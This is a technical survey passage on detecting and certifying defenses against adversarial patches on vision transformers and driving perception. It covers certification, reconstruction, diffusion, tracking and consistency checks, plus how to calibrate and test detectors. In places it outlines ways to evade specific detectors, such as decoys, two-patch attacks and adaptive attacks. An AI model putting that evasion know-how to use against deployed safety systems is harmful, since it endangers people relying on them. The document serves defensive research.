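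Training on masked images helps the network tolerate masks. Xiang and colleagues blanked out two 128-pixel squares at random in each training image. This doubled the certified accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, from 39.4% to 78.8%, but added only 2.7 points for the ViT on ImageNet.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser had 77.2% accuracy against an ordinary patch attack at one random position. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the attack used twice as many optimization steps and had ten positions to choose from. A stronger attack could lower it further, but not below the certified 63.6% for those images.

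Wrong assumptions about the patch are a more serious problem than slow running times. If the real patch is larger than the estimate, the certificate no longer applies. Overestimating is safer because clean accuracy hardly changes and certified accuracy falls gradually, from 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch to 20.5% for a 112-pixel one.

Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defense must cover. Xiang and colleagues used masks designed for six different shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from long thin strips to squares. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.

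### Higher figures from a single round

*CertMask* (November 2025) has the highest certified accuracy among these defenses. With a ViT and the same 2% patch, it reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, which it lists as the best earlier certified defense on transformers.

CertMask uses only one round of masks. The masks overlap enough that every possible patch lies completely inside at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree and one label has exactly k votes, it returns that label, on the reasoning that these votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

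*CertMask* proves that its masks cover every position often enough, but it proves nothing about the voting rule, which can fail. Suppose exactly six masks cover the whole patch, and the model predicts "dog" with each of them. A seventh mask covers all but the last few rows of the patch and also yields "dog", while the remaining masks yield "toaster". "Dog" now has seven votes instead of six, so the rule falls back on the most common label and returns "toaster". Covering part of a patch can be enough to disable it, so such extra votes are likely even if the attacker does nothing to cause them.

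The 75.5% may therefore measure something weaker than PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Against a 3% patch, CertMask's certified accuracy fell from 78.6% with k = 1 to 74.0% with k = 6. This decline makes sense if an image counts as certified when every masked prediction is correct, because more masks give more chances to fail. Using the same set of masks six times gave exactly the same figures as using it once, which also fits. But correct predictions under each mask alone guarantee only that an attack causes a disagreement, as in Minority Reports. On this reading, the 75.5% should be compared with Minority Reports' 74.3%, and the large gain over PatchCleanser comes mostly from a weaker guarantee.

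The claim of greater speed is doubtful as well. *CertMask* states that its running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square, but it gives no measured times. For the 2% patch it uses 48-pixel masks, and its own formula gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

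masks, each of which needs a run of the network. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when its masks agree and at most 666 when they don't, if it stores its results.

### When the attack has a second region

A certificate for one region doesn't cover an attack that places a decoy outside that region. The proof relies on a mask that makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask. A mask that covers only the harmful patch leaves the decoy visible, so the proof doesn't establish what the network will predict for the masked image. *CertMask* likewise extends its guarantee to several patches only if they are close enough together for one mask to cover them.

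PatchCleanser may still work in practice against a decoy that only draws attention. When a mask covers the harmful patch, no evidence for "toaster" remains, because the decoy supplies none. The label would then probably return to "dog", unless the decoy draws so much attention that too little is left for the dog.

PatchCleanser can fail without warning when an image contains two adversarial patches. Suppose an attacker places toaster patches in two opposite corners, and either one alone is enough to cause the error. Each of the 36 masks leaves at least one patch visible, so all 36 predictions are "toaster". Because the predictions agree, PatchCleanser returns that label after the first round. SentiNet and TaintRadar have an advantage here because a saliency map can mark both patches at once. SentiNet's masks covered substantial parts of both patches in 97.4% of images with two patches, and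 TaintRadar detected 91.5% of such attacks.

To certify against two regions, PatchCleanser has to treat each pair of masks as a single mask. With six positions per axis, the first round grows from 36 images to 630, or from about 0.6 to 10.5 seconds at the ViT's normal speed. The certificate then requires correct predictions under every combination of two such pairs. Two pairs can have four different masks between them, or share one or both:

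$$\binom{36}{4} + \binom{36}{3} + \binom{36}{2} = 58{,}905 + 7{,}140 + 630 = 66{,}675$$

Checking one test image would take almost 19 minutes. Four 64-pixel masks can also hide up to a third of the image, so fewer images pass the check.

Xiang and colleagues measured this loss on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%. On ImageNette, an easier set with ten classes, it was 89.2% against two squares and 95.6% against one.

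A deployed system could run the 630 mask pairs only on suspicious images. Single masks can't select these images, because the single-mask predictions all agree when an image contains two patches that are each enough to cause the wrong prediction. The system would need a different signal, such as texture or an unusual attention pattern.

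## Comparing the input with a reconstruction, its context or other frames

Masking every possible pair of regions takes hundreds of runs of the network. A detector can use less computation by obtaining a second view of the scene that the patch should affect less, and measuring how much the two views differ. The second view can be a reconstruction of the image, an earlier video frame, or an estimate of what an object is from its size and movement.

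### Rebuilding an image from half of its squares

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) makes the second view with a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to fill in missing parts of images. It trains only on clean images, with half of the squares in each image hidden, and learns to predict the hidden half.

To check an image x for a patch, ViTGuard hides a random half of its squares and uses an autoencoder to rebuild them from the visible half. It then rebuilds the other half in the same way and combines the two rebuilt halves into a new image x′. A single pass would leave a one-square patch untouched half of the time. Two passes replace every square, but a larger patch can still influence the result. A patch of four squares falls entirely into one half only about 12% of the time. Otherwise, part of the patch is visible while the autoencoder rebuilds the rest.

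The ViT then processes both images, and ViTGuard compares two quantities at a chosen layer l. One is the class token's attention over the squares, which ViTGuard computes by attention rollout, the method that Gu and colleagues used for their maps. The other is the class token itself:

$$d_{\text{attn}} = \|\text{attn}_l(x) - \text{attn}_l(x')\|_2, \qquad d_{\text{cls}} = \|\text{cls}_l(x) - \text{cls}_l(x')\|_2$$

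ViTGuard flags the image if either distance exceeds its threshold. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

### The change in attention instead of its size

The first distance depends on how attention differs between the two images, so a square can receive a lot of attention without raising an alarm. The table shows two invented images with three squares each.

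| Image | Attention in the original | Attention in the reconstruction | Largest weight in the original | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with an attention sink | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Attacked | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A detector based on the largest attention weight would score the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one, whereas ViTGuard gives the attacked image a far higher score. This advantage depends on the attention sink staying in the same place in the reconstruction. If small reconstruction errors moved it to another background square, the clean image would also have a large distance.

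A decoy should make ViTGuard more likely to flag an image, because the reconstruction replaces the decoy too and removes the attention it drew, but Sun and colleagues didn't test decoys. Like DetectViT, ViTGuard doesn't report where the attack is.

They tested whether it helps to compare the input and its reconstruction inside the network. They kept the autoencoder and changed only what was compared, using a ViT and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel images. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against Patch-Fool, the attack on attention by Fu and colleagues, comparing attention gave an AUC of 0.99, while comparing output probabilities gave 0.83, the class token 0.78 and pixels 0.67.

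### How often ViTGuard detects patches

The table gives true positive rates for both distances together, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. ViT-16 and ViT-32 divide the image into squares 16 and 32 pixels wide. Patch-Fool changed four squares for ViT-16 and one for ViT-32, about 2% of the image in both cases. PGD is a standard attack that changes every pixel slightly.

| Data set | Model | Patch-Fool, 1% / 5% | PGD, 1% / 5% |
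|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-16 | 99.7% / 100% | 95.6% / 99.7% |
| | ViT-32 | 98.5% / 99.5% | 89.5% / 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-16 | 99.7% / 99.9% | 89.8% / 99.9% |
| | ViT-32 | 98.6% / 99.5% | 86.3% / 99.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-16 | 93.4% / 97.3% | 99.9% / 100% |
| | ViT-32 | 71.8% / 83.7% | 99.9% / 100% |

Detection may be even worse on full-resolution photographs than on Tiny-ImageNet, where the patch results were already lower. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide before the ViT enlarges them to 224, so a 16-pixel square contains little more than two original pixels in each direction, and the autoencoder can easily reconstruct it from its neighbours. Tiny-ImageNet images have twice as much detail in each direction, and full-resolution photographs have more still.

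Both patch attacks in the tests, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, target attention. Against a patch that works through the value vectors, the detector might have to rely on the class token. Against Patch-Fool, the class token did worse than attention on the ordinary ViT but better on two variants, DeiT (AUC 0.998 versus 0.896) and CaiT (0.901 versus 0.687).

Sun and colleagues also compared ViTGuard with the defense by Liu, Guo and colleagues, which masks the squares that receive the most attention. On the two CIFAR sets, fewer than 1% of patch attacks evaded ViTGuard at a false positive rate of 1%, while 3.9% to 9.8% succeeded against the masking defense. This favours the change in attention over its size as a signal, but the comparison is uneven because ViTGuard only had to detect the attack, whereas the masking defense had to restore the correct label.

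For the adaptive test, Sun and colleagues added both distances to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes the whole image. The adapted attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With ViTGuard set to a false positive rate of 1%, 24.3% of attacks on CIFAR-100 and 11.6% on Tiny-ImageNet succeeded without being detected. At a false positive rate of 5%, these rates fell to 6.7% and 5.6%. The ordinary attack fools the classifier almost every time, so trying to evade the detector clearly makes the attack less successful, but 24.3% is still a high success rate.

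These tests did not include an adaptive patch. Sun and colleagues argue that the random masks make an attack harder to optimize. An attacker could average over many masks, much as designers of printed patches average over camera angles, but the published attack objective does not include such an average.

The autoencoder takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.2 for the classifier, and the classifier also has to run a second time.

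### Denoising the same picture twice

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise step by step. An earlier defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, found no noise level at which this worked against patches, because low levels left the patch in place and high levels destroyed the rest of the image.

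At a level in between, however, repeated denoising gave results that differed most inside the patch. Wei and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has learned what natural images look like, and a patch doesn't fit that pattern. Their defense, DIFFender, uses the disagreement to find the patch:

1. It adds random noise to the image, at half of the maximum level.
2. It removes the noise twice, each time in a single step. A text prompt such as "adversarial" guides the first result, $x_a$, and an empty prompt guides the second, $x_b$.
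3. It repeats this three times, averages the absolute differences, and marks the areas above a threshold:

$$\hat{M} = \text{Binarize}\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \big|x_a^{i} - x_b^{i}\big|\Big)$$

4. It smooths the mask and enlarges it slightly.
5. It fills the masked area with new content, using the full sequence of denoising steps and a prompt such as "clean".

In the final version, learned vectors replace the words in the prompts. Wei and colleagues tuned these vectors on eight images, all attacked with the method of Brown and colleagues.

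The test used 512 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly, with patches covering 5% of each image. The first two attacks in the table are adaptive and use BPDA to get gradients through the defense. The other two are not designed around the defense. RHDE searches for the most harmful position for an ordinary sticker, such as a cartoon.

| Network | Defense | No attack | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
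|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | None | 100% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 64.8% | 39.8% |
| | DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| | Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| | SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 41.0% |
| | DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| Swin-S | None | 100% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 78.1% | 51.6% |
| | SAC | 93.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 54.9% |
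| | DIFFender | 93.8% | 94.5% | 85.9% | 82.4% | 70.3% |

On Swin-S, DIFFender beats SAC by less than two points, or fewer than ten images, against the two adaptive attacks. Its lead grows to 15 points against stickers, which makes sense because SAC was trained on patches that look like noise. Even with DIFFender, Inception-v3 misclassifies almost half of the images with stickers.

Most of the benefit comes from finding the patch. When Wei and colleagues blanked out the marked area instead of filling it, accuracy on Inception-v3 against the first attack was still 84.0%. Patch size had a larger effect than filling, with accuracy falling from 86.1% for patches covering 0.5% of the image to 56.6% for those covering 15%. For printed patches at various angles and distances, the network classified 73.8% to 80.9% of frames correctly with the defense and 28.9% to 41.8% without it.

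A decoy with a strange texture should also appear in the mask, which is harmless if the patch appears there too. But DIFFender normalizes the differences before applying the threshold, so a very conspicuous decoy might push the patch below the threshold, as a sharp mark can with Local Gradients Smoothing.

Wei and colleagues give only relative running times. Finding the patch takes six single-step predictions, while filling it takes the full sequence of steps. *DIFFender* (2023), the original paper on the method, reports that filling takes several times as much computation as finding, and the method fills only after it detects a patch. An attacker who triggers a detection on every frame would therefore make the filling stage run every time. Sun and colleagues left diffusion defenses out of their comparison because some need hundreds of steps per image.

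### Following a suspect object through a video

In a video, information from one frame can help find the patch in the next. *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) does this with a method called ACAT, which was tested on convolutional networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The "attention" in ACAT is a set of weights for the channels of an early layer (the separate feature maps that the layer produces) and is unrelated to a ViT's attention weights.

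ACAT needs another defense to find the object first. Rossolini and colleagues use their earlier Z-Mask, which looks for over-activation. ACAT then compares each channel's average activation inside and outside the mask:

$$\sigma_c = \mathcal{N}\big(\overline{h}_c^{\,\text{in}} - \overline{h}_c^{\,\text{out}}\big)$$

The function 𝒩 sets negative differences to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. Suppose three channels average 8, 5 and 2 inside the mask and 2, 3 and 4 outside it. The differences are 6, 2 and −2, so the weights are 1, 0.33 and 0.

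In the next frame, ACAT squares the weights and adds up the channels to make a heatmap. The first channel gets full weight, the second one ninth of that, and the third none. ACAT masks every position above a threshold slightly higher than the highest heatmap value outside the previous mask. The rest of the network then runs on the masked features, so each frame needs only one run, whereas Z-Mask needs a second run whenever it detects an attack. When the masked area becomes too small, ACAT stops tracking and Z-Mask takes over again.

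Rossolini and colleagues inserted moving patches into three videos of real streets. With a perfect first mask, ACAT's masks had an IoU of about 92% on one network and 86% on the other. Without the channel weights, the IoU was 12% to 16% on the first network and almost zero on the second. Z-Mask alone reached 66% to 75%. ACAT did about equally well on two versions of the patches, one optimized to cause less over-activation than the other. Neither was optimized against the channel weights.

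ACAT can be worse than no defense if its initial mask is poor. In one simulated scene, an adversarial billboard lowered the network's mean IoU by 2.93 points without a defense, by 5.92 points with ACAT starting from Z-Mask's mask, and by 0.63 points with ACAT starting from a perfect mask.

An attacker could also use a decoy against the published algorithm, because it doesn't run Z-Mask while ACAT is tracking something. If the decoy triggered Z-Mask and stayed in view, ACAT could keep tracking it while a harmful patch entered the scene. ACAT would mask the patch only if the patch activated the same channels as the decoy. Running Z-Mask every few frames would reduce this risk but make the algorithm somewhat slower.

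### Checking a label against size, surroundings and movement

A sticker can make a detector label a car "pedestrian" without changing the car's length or how it moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) therefore checks an object's label against its track over time. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues) instead reconstructs an object's component parts and compares them with the output of the detector and tracker.

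Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combine several checks for driverless cars. PhySense first estimates a three-dimensional box around each detected object, then collects four kinds of evidence about what the object is:

- Size, which it compares with the sizes of known objects in existing datasets.
- Texture, from eight small areas of the object's surface.
- Behaviour, such as turning left, which a recurrent network recognizes from the object's path.
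- Interactions, such as one car following another, which it identifies with fixed rules.

The motion evidence includes acceleration. If c(t) is an object's position along one axis and f is the frame rate, then

$$a(t) = f^2\big[c(t) - 2c(t - 1/f) + c(t - 2/f)\big]$$

This estimate is very sensitive to errors in position. At 10 frames per second, a 10-centimetre error in the latest position changes the estimated acceleration by 10 m/s², about as much as very hard braking. PhySense therefore needs the other evidence to make up for noisy measurements.

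PhySense combines the evidence in a graph with a node for each object and an edge for each interacting pair. It looks for the set of labels with the highest total score over all nodes and edges, using learned weights for behaviours and interactions. If the label it chooses for an object differs from the one from the car's vision system, PhySense raises an alarm and can substitute its own.

The table gives results for the larger of two patch sizes. The results for smaller patches were almost the same.

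| Data set | Attacked objects | Attacks detected | Correct label restored | False positive rate | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15,810 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% | 41 ms |
| KITTI | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 28 ms |
| Carla (simulated) | 13,089 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% | 37 ms |

The paper also reports a false negative rate of 5.43% for the first row, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 99.65%. PhySense learned to recognize behaviours partly from nuScenes and KITTI sequences, so it may do less well on roads unlike the ones in those datasets.

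Size was the most useful evidence. Without it, the share of correctly restored labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2%. The share was 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. The earlier track-based check by Man and colleagues detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false positive rate of 23.3%. Jujutsu, which pastes suspicious regions onto other images, missed 79.8% of attacks because the adversarial patches often failed to cause the same error on those images.

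On the project's website, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report similar results from 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, though they were slightly worse when something blocked the view of an object. They also tested attackers who knew about the defense, and concluded that PhySense makes attacks considerably harder but is "not bulletproof".

An attention decoy should not affect the size and movement checks. However, PhySense identifies the mislabelled object, not where the patch is on it. It also starts from detected objects, so it would have nothing to check if a patch hid a person completely. With a single photograph, it would have no evidence from movement.

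### When a clean scene disagrees with its second view

ViTGuard and DIFFender both need a generative model that suits the images they will process. When Wei and colleagues ran the ordinary version of DIFFender on clean infrared images of pedestrians, the object detector failed on 42.2% of the images it had previously handled correctly. After they adapted the defense to infrared, the detector failed on 7.0%. Image size can also cause errors. When Yu and colleagues applied DiffPure to images larger than those its model was trained on, the output had repeated wheel shapes on vehicles.

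Familiar images can also differ from their reconstructions. DIFFender made Inception-v3 misclassify 8.6% of the patch-free ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. Signs with lettering are probably a problem for ViTGuard, because a hidden word can't be inferred from the wall around it.

ACAT needs video in which the scene changes gradually. A sudden change in lighting could make its channel weights and threshold outdated. ACAT would also mask a harmless object that activates the same channels as the suspect. If Z-Mask marks a clean traffic sign by mistake, ACAT may keep hiding that sign from the network for many frames.

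PhySense also needs video and objects of known types. Yu and colleagues tested five classes: bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks. A car on the back of a transporter, or a person on an electric scooter, could have a correct label and still move like something else. Most errors in the tests were confusions between cars and trucks, which are often similar in size and behavior.

The false positive rate is about 5% per object, so a false alarm is more likely in heavy traffic. With 20 objects in view and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65%. A designer could avoid many of these alarms by ignoring disagreements between the labels "car" and "truck", because a self-driving car would usually react to both in the same way.

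## Setting thresholds, combining signals and testing the detector

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. Published thresholds and false positive rates rarely carry over to a new camera or model, so anyone who builds a detector has to set the threshold and measure the false positive rate again.

### Calibrating on clean images

The order of the steps matters, because a threshold chosen after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is.

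1. Collect clean images from the cameras, places and times of day where the detector will run. Include harmless oddities, such as posters, lettering and dirt on the lens.
2. Divide them into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all frames from one recording in the same set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.
3. Decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate, and find the threshold that gives this rate on the calibration set.
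4. Fix the threshold and every other setting, then measure the false positive rate on the test set.
5. Run attacked images through the unchanged detector to measure the true positive rate.

For step 3, let f be the tolerable false positive rate and n the number of calibration images. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-f) \rceil$$

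If later clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, each exceeds this threshold with probability at most f. The method needs at least 1/f − 1 calibration images, which is 588 for f = 0.17% and 9,999 for f = 0.01%.

With fewer images, a designer has to assume something about the shape of the score distribution, as in DetectViT's three-standard-deviation rule. Huang and colleagues also tried the 99th percentile of 128 calibration scores, which requires no such assumption. Two scores that each flag 1% of clean images should together flag at most 2%. The measured rates on four models were 0.52%, 4.29%, 5.14% and 6.32%. Part of the excess may be chance, because the 99th percentile of 128 scores depends on the two or three highest. The rest probably comes from the mismatch between calibration and test photographs, which no formula can correct.

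No general-purpose set of photographs solves this problem. In the same experiments, 128 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC gave the lowest false positive rate of seven sources on one model (0.16%) and the highest on another (13.73%).

The size of the clean test set limits how low a false-alarm rate a designer can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean images, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

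### How many alarms are true

A detector that catches every attack can still produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of inputs that carry an attack, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

DetectViT's best result was on a backdoor, where it detected 100% of attacks and falsely flagged 0.17% of clean inputs. Huang and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of the test images, and at that rate 97% of alarms are true. If one input in 10,000 carries an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and cause about 1,700 false alarms, so only about 5.6% of alarms are true.

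The table repeats the calculation for other attack rates. The last column uses the false positive rate that the same detector had on the same model when calibrated on photographs of food.

| Share of inputs attacked | True alarms if f = 0.17% | True alarms if f = 8.52% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 38% |
| 1% | 86% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 5.6% | 0.1% |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be true. A camera that records 10 frames per second produces 864,000 frames a day, so a false positive rate of 0.17% would flag about 1,470 clean frames daily. That is too many for a system that stops a vehicle at every alarm, but it may be acceptable if an alarm only starts a slower check, such as masking regions and running the network again.

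An average attack rate can also be misleading, because attacked video frames come in clusters. A sticker on a road sign affects most of the frames that show the sign and no others. Counting alarms per event, such as one drive past one sign, is more informative than counting them per frame.

### Requiring either signal or both

A detector with two signals can raise an alarm when either one exceeds its threshold, or only when both do. If the signals have true positive rates t₁ and t₂ and are independent on attacked images, the combined rates are

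$$t_{\text{either}} = t_1 + t_2 - t_1 t_2, \qquad t_{\text{both}} = t_1 t_2$$

The same formulas give the false positive rates when the signals are independent on clean images. Two signals that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of clean images would catch 99% and flag 1.99% under the either-signal rule. Under the both-signals rule, they would catch 81% and flag 0.01%.

The two signals are often not independent on attacked images, because a single attack changes both. DetectViT's results on the TrojViT backdoor provide a check on this. Used on its own, the agreement score flagged 90.40% of triggered images and 4.22% of clean ones, and the entropy score flagged 44.20% and 1.76%. Huang and colleagues also report how often at least one signal flagged an image. Subtracting that rate from the sum of the two individual rates gives how often both did.

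| Rule | Images | Predicted from independence | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | Triggered | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Both signals | Triggered | 40.0% | 43.8% |
| Either signal | Clean | 5.91% | 5.94% |
| Both signals | Clean | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The agreement score missed 48 of the 500 triggered images. If the two scores were independent, the entropy score would have caught about 21 of those 48, but it caught only 2. Both scores come from the same attention weights, so both miss triggers that barely disturb attention.

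On clean images, the predictions were close to the measured rates, but a designer can't assume this will always hold, because an unusual scene may raise both signals at once. If two signals each have a false positive rate of 1%, both will fire on 0.01% of clean images if they are independent, but on 1% if the same images trigger both. The same problem arises when a system requires alarms on several consecutive frames, since a harmless poster that triggers an alarm on one frame will probably trigger one on the next.

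If the detector flags an input when either signal crosses its threshold, its false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two signals' separate rates, even if the signals aren't independent. A designer who can tolerate a 0.1% false positive rate can therefore calibrate each signal to 0.05%.

Under the both-signals rule, an informed attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping just one signal low. Under the either-signal rule, the attacker has to keep both low while still causing the error, which is harder when the signals have different sources, such as pixel texture and the effect of masking. Even without an informed attacker, the both-signals rule would have missed every image with BadVision's faint trigger, because only DetectViT's entropy score responded to it. Whatever the rule, the detector needs testing as a whole, with counts of the images that trigger neither signal, one signal or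 both.

### Patches the detector has never seen

A detector that learns from examples may recognize particular patches rather than attacks in general. Kumar and Agarwal (*The Unseen Adversaries*, 2026) tested this by pasting ten existing patches onto 2,000 ImageNet and 2,000 COCO photographs. They used the convolutional network VGG16 and a ViT to extract features from each image, then trained simple classifiers on these features to separate clean images from patched ones.

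In the first test, Kumar and Agarwal trained and tested the classifier on images with the same patch. In the second, they trained it on one patch and tested it on the other nine. They repeated both tests with each of the ten patches as the training patch. The table gives average accuracy for a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which did best on unseen patches.

| Features | Photographs | Same patch | Unseen patches |
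|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9% | 69.3% |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8% | 79.9% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5% | 76.9% |

AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, scored highest on familiar patches, reaching 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet with VGG16 features. But AdaBoost and random forests lost the most accuracy on unseen patches, so choosing a detector by its score on familiar patches would have meant picking one of the worst for unseen ones.

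Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training. On ImageNet with ViT features, the SGD classifier averaged 84% on unseen patches after training on the best patch and 73% after training on the worst. With VGG16 features, the worst training patch gave 57%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give if the test sets were balanced.

*The Unseen Adversaries* reports accuracy but no separate false positive rate. Its ViT results on COCO put an upper limit on that rate if each test had equal numbers of clean and patched images, and both tests used the same clean images. Under those assumptions, an accuracy of 96.8% on familiar patches means the false positive rate was at most 6.4%. The same classifier would have the same rate in the test on unseen patches, where its accuracy was 79.9%, so it would have detected between 60% and 66% of those patches.

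When Kumar and Agarwal added visual noise that the classifier hadn't seen in training, its accuracy on unseen patches fell by another five to six points.

Other researchers had also optimized the patches against three convolutional networks, and they lowered a ViT classifier's accuracy only from 85.10% to 82.68%. For someone protecting a ViT, the study therefore measures how well a detector recognizes pasted patches, most of which would not have caused an error. The study included no harmless stickers for comparison, so it's also unclear how much the detectors learned about adversarial patterns and how much about squares that don't belong in a photograph.

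More varied training patches can help, but not reliably. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* built a data set of 94,000 images with 94 patches and retrained three defenses on part of it. The test used AdvCloak, a patch that hides people from object detectors and was left out of training. Retraining raised the average precision at finding people from 4.17% to 71.29% with SAC and from 52.21% to 73.16% with NAPGuard, but only from 18.29% to 22.36% with Adyolo. Retraining NAPGuard on the smaller APRICOT data set instead lowered its average precision to 43.85%.

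### Several regions at once

Many defenses assume a single patch. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) measured how much accuracy several defended models lose when LaVAN patches appear in up to four corners of an image. The paper's own defense first replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours. It then classifies many copies of the image that each show only a small part of it and combines the results in a vote, without flagging an attack or reporting where the patches are.

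The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet. The last two columns have the same total patch area.

| Model | One 1% patch | Four 1% patches | One 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered-ViT | 53.2% | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Smoothed-ViT | 43.8% | 31.2% | 35.3% |
| ECViT | 36.9% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| ResNet50 with smoothing | 30.2% | 18.3% | 20.1% |

The three older models lost between 11.9 and 13.7 points when the attack went from one patch to four. Most of that loss came from the larger altered area, since they lost between 8.5 and 12.2 points with a single 4% patch. Splitting the area into four patches took away at most another 4.1 points. Filtered-ViT lost 6.9 points and did better against four small patches than against one large one.

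Several details make the size of its advantage uncertain. The filter looks at windows of up to 7 by 7 pixels, but a 1% patch in a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide. Near the middle of the patch, a window contains only patch pixels, so the filter can smooth the patch but can't replace it with background. The filter also gives more weight to pixels with high attention, so it would favour a patch that draws attention. The reported clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four, even though clean images have no patches.

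Patches in fixed corners may also be easy to defend against. In one version of the voting method, each copy shows a vertical strip of the image. The two left-hand patches then spoil the same votes because they lie in the same columns, so four patches at different horizontal positions would spoil more votes. Khanal and colleagues report no tests with other arrangements or with an attacker who takes the filter into account.

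Adding patches weakened defenses less in tests on object detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, going from one patch to three lowered the average precision of an undefended YOLOv3 from 32.20% to 27.14%. Average precision fell from 87.42% to 82.09% with NutNet, which finds patches by their reconstruction error, and from 61.92% to 57.33% with SAC. The defended detectors lost about as much as the undefended one, so the extra patches did not much reduce the benefit of either defense. Both defenses can mark several regions in one pass, unlike a defense that searches for a single mask position.

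A useful test varies the number and positions of the patches while keeping their total area constant. It should also pair a conspicuous patch with an inconspicuous one, because a detector that stops after finding the first may miss the other.

### Controls for a detector that uses attention

A high detection rate on ordinary patches doesn't show what an attention-based detector responds to. Testing it on six kinds of image, including images with a patch, random pixels or a natural object, helps to distinguish the possibilities. The patch, random pixels and object should have the same size and position.

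| Image | Desired alarm | Desired location | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | No | None | Attention sinks, or a threshold that is too low |
| Random pixels | No | None | A response to unusual texture or to covering the scene |
| Natural object | No | None | A response to any prominent object |
| Harmful patch | Yes | The patch | A patch that needs little attention |
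| Attention-drawing region alone | Decide before the test | That region | A signal tied to one kind of pattern |
| Harmful patch and separate attention-drawing region | Yes | The harmful patch | A location based on attention rather than influence |

The last row reproduces the decoy experiment. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues optimize a decoy independently of the harmful patch, so testers can compare each region alone with the two together. If the harmful patch alone triggers the alarm but the pair doesn't, the decoy has hidden the attack. If the pair still triggers the alarm but the detector locates the decoy instead of the patch, the detector can warn of the attack but can't guide a repair.

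The natural-object control should include some objects that affect the prediction. Khanal and colleagues describe a chest X-ray of a patient with a pacemaker, which an ordinary ViT mistook for a lung mass in 74% of trials. The pacemaker is small, has sharp edges and causes a wrong answer, but nobody put it there to fool the network. A detector that flags it has found a real problem but raised a false alarm about an attack, so the designer has to decide in advance how to count such cases.

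Localization needs the same control. The robot defense in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* ranks tokens by how much they contribute to its alarm score, then masks the highest-ranked ones until the score falls below the threshold or the mask reaches a size limit. The robot's own arm also ranks highly, so a falling score does not prove that the mask covers the patch.

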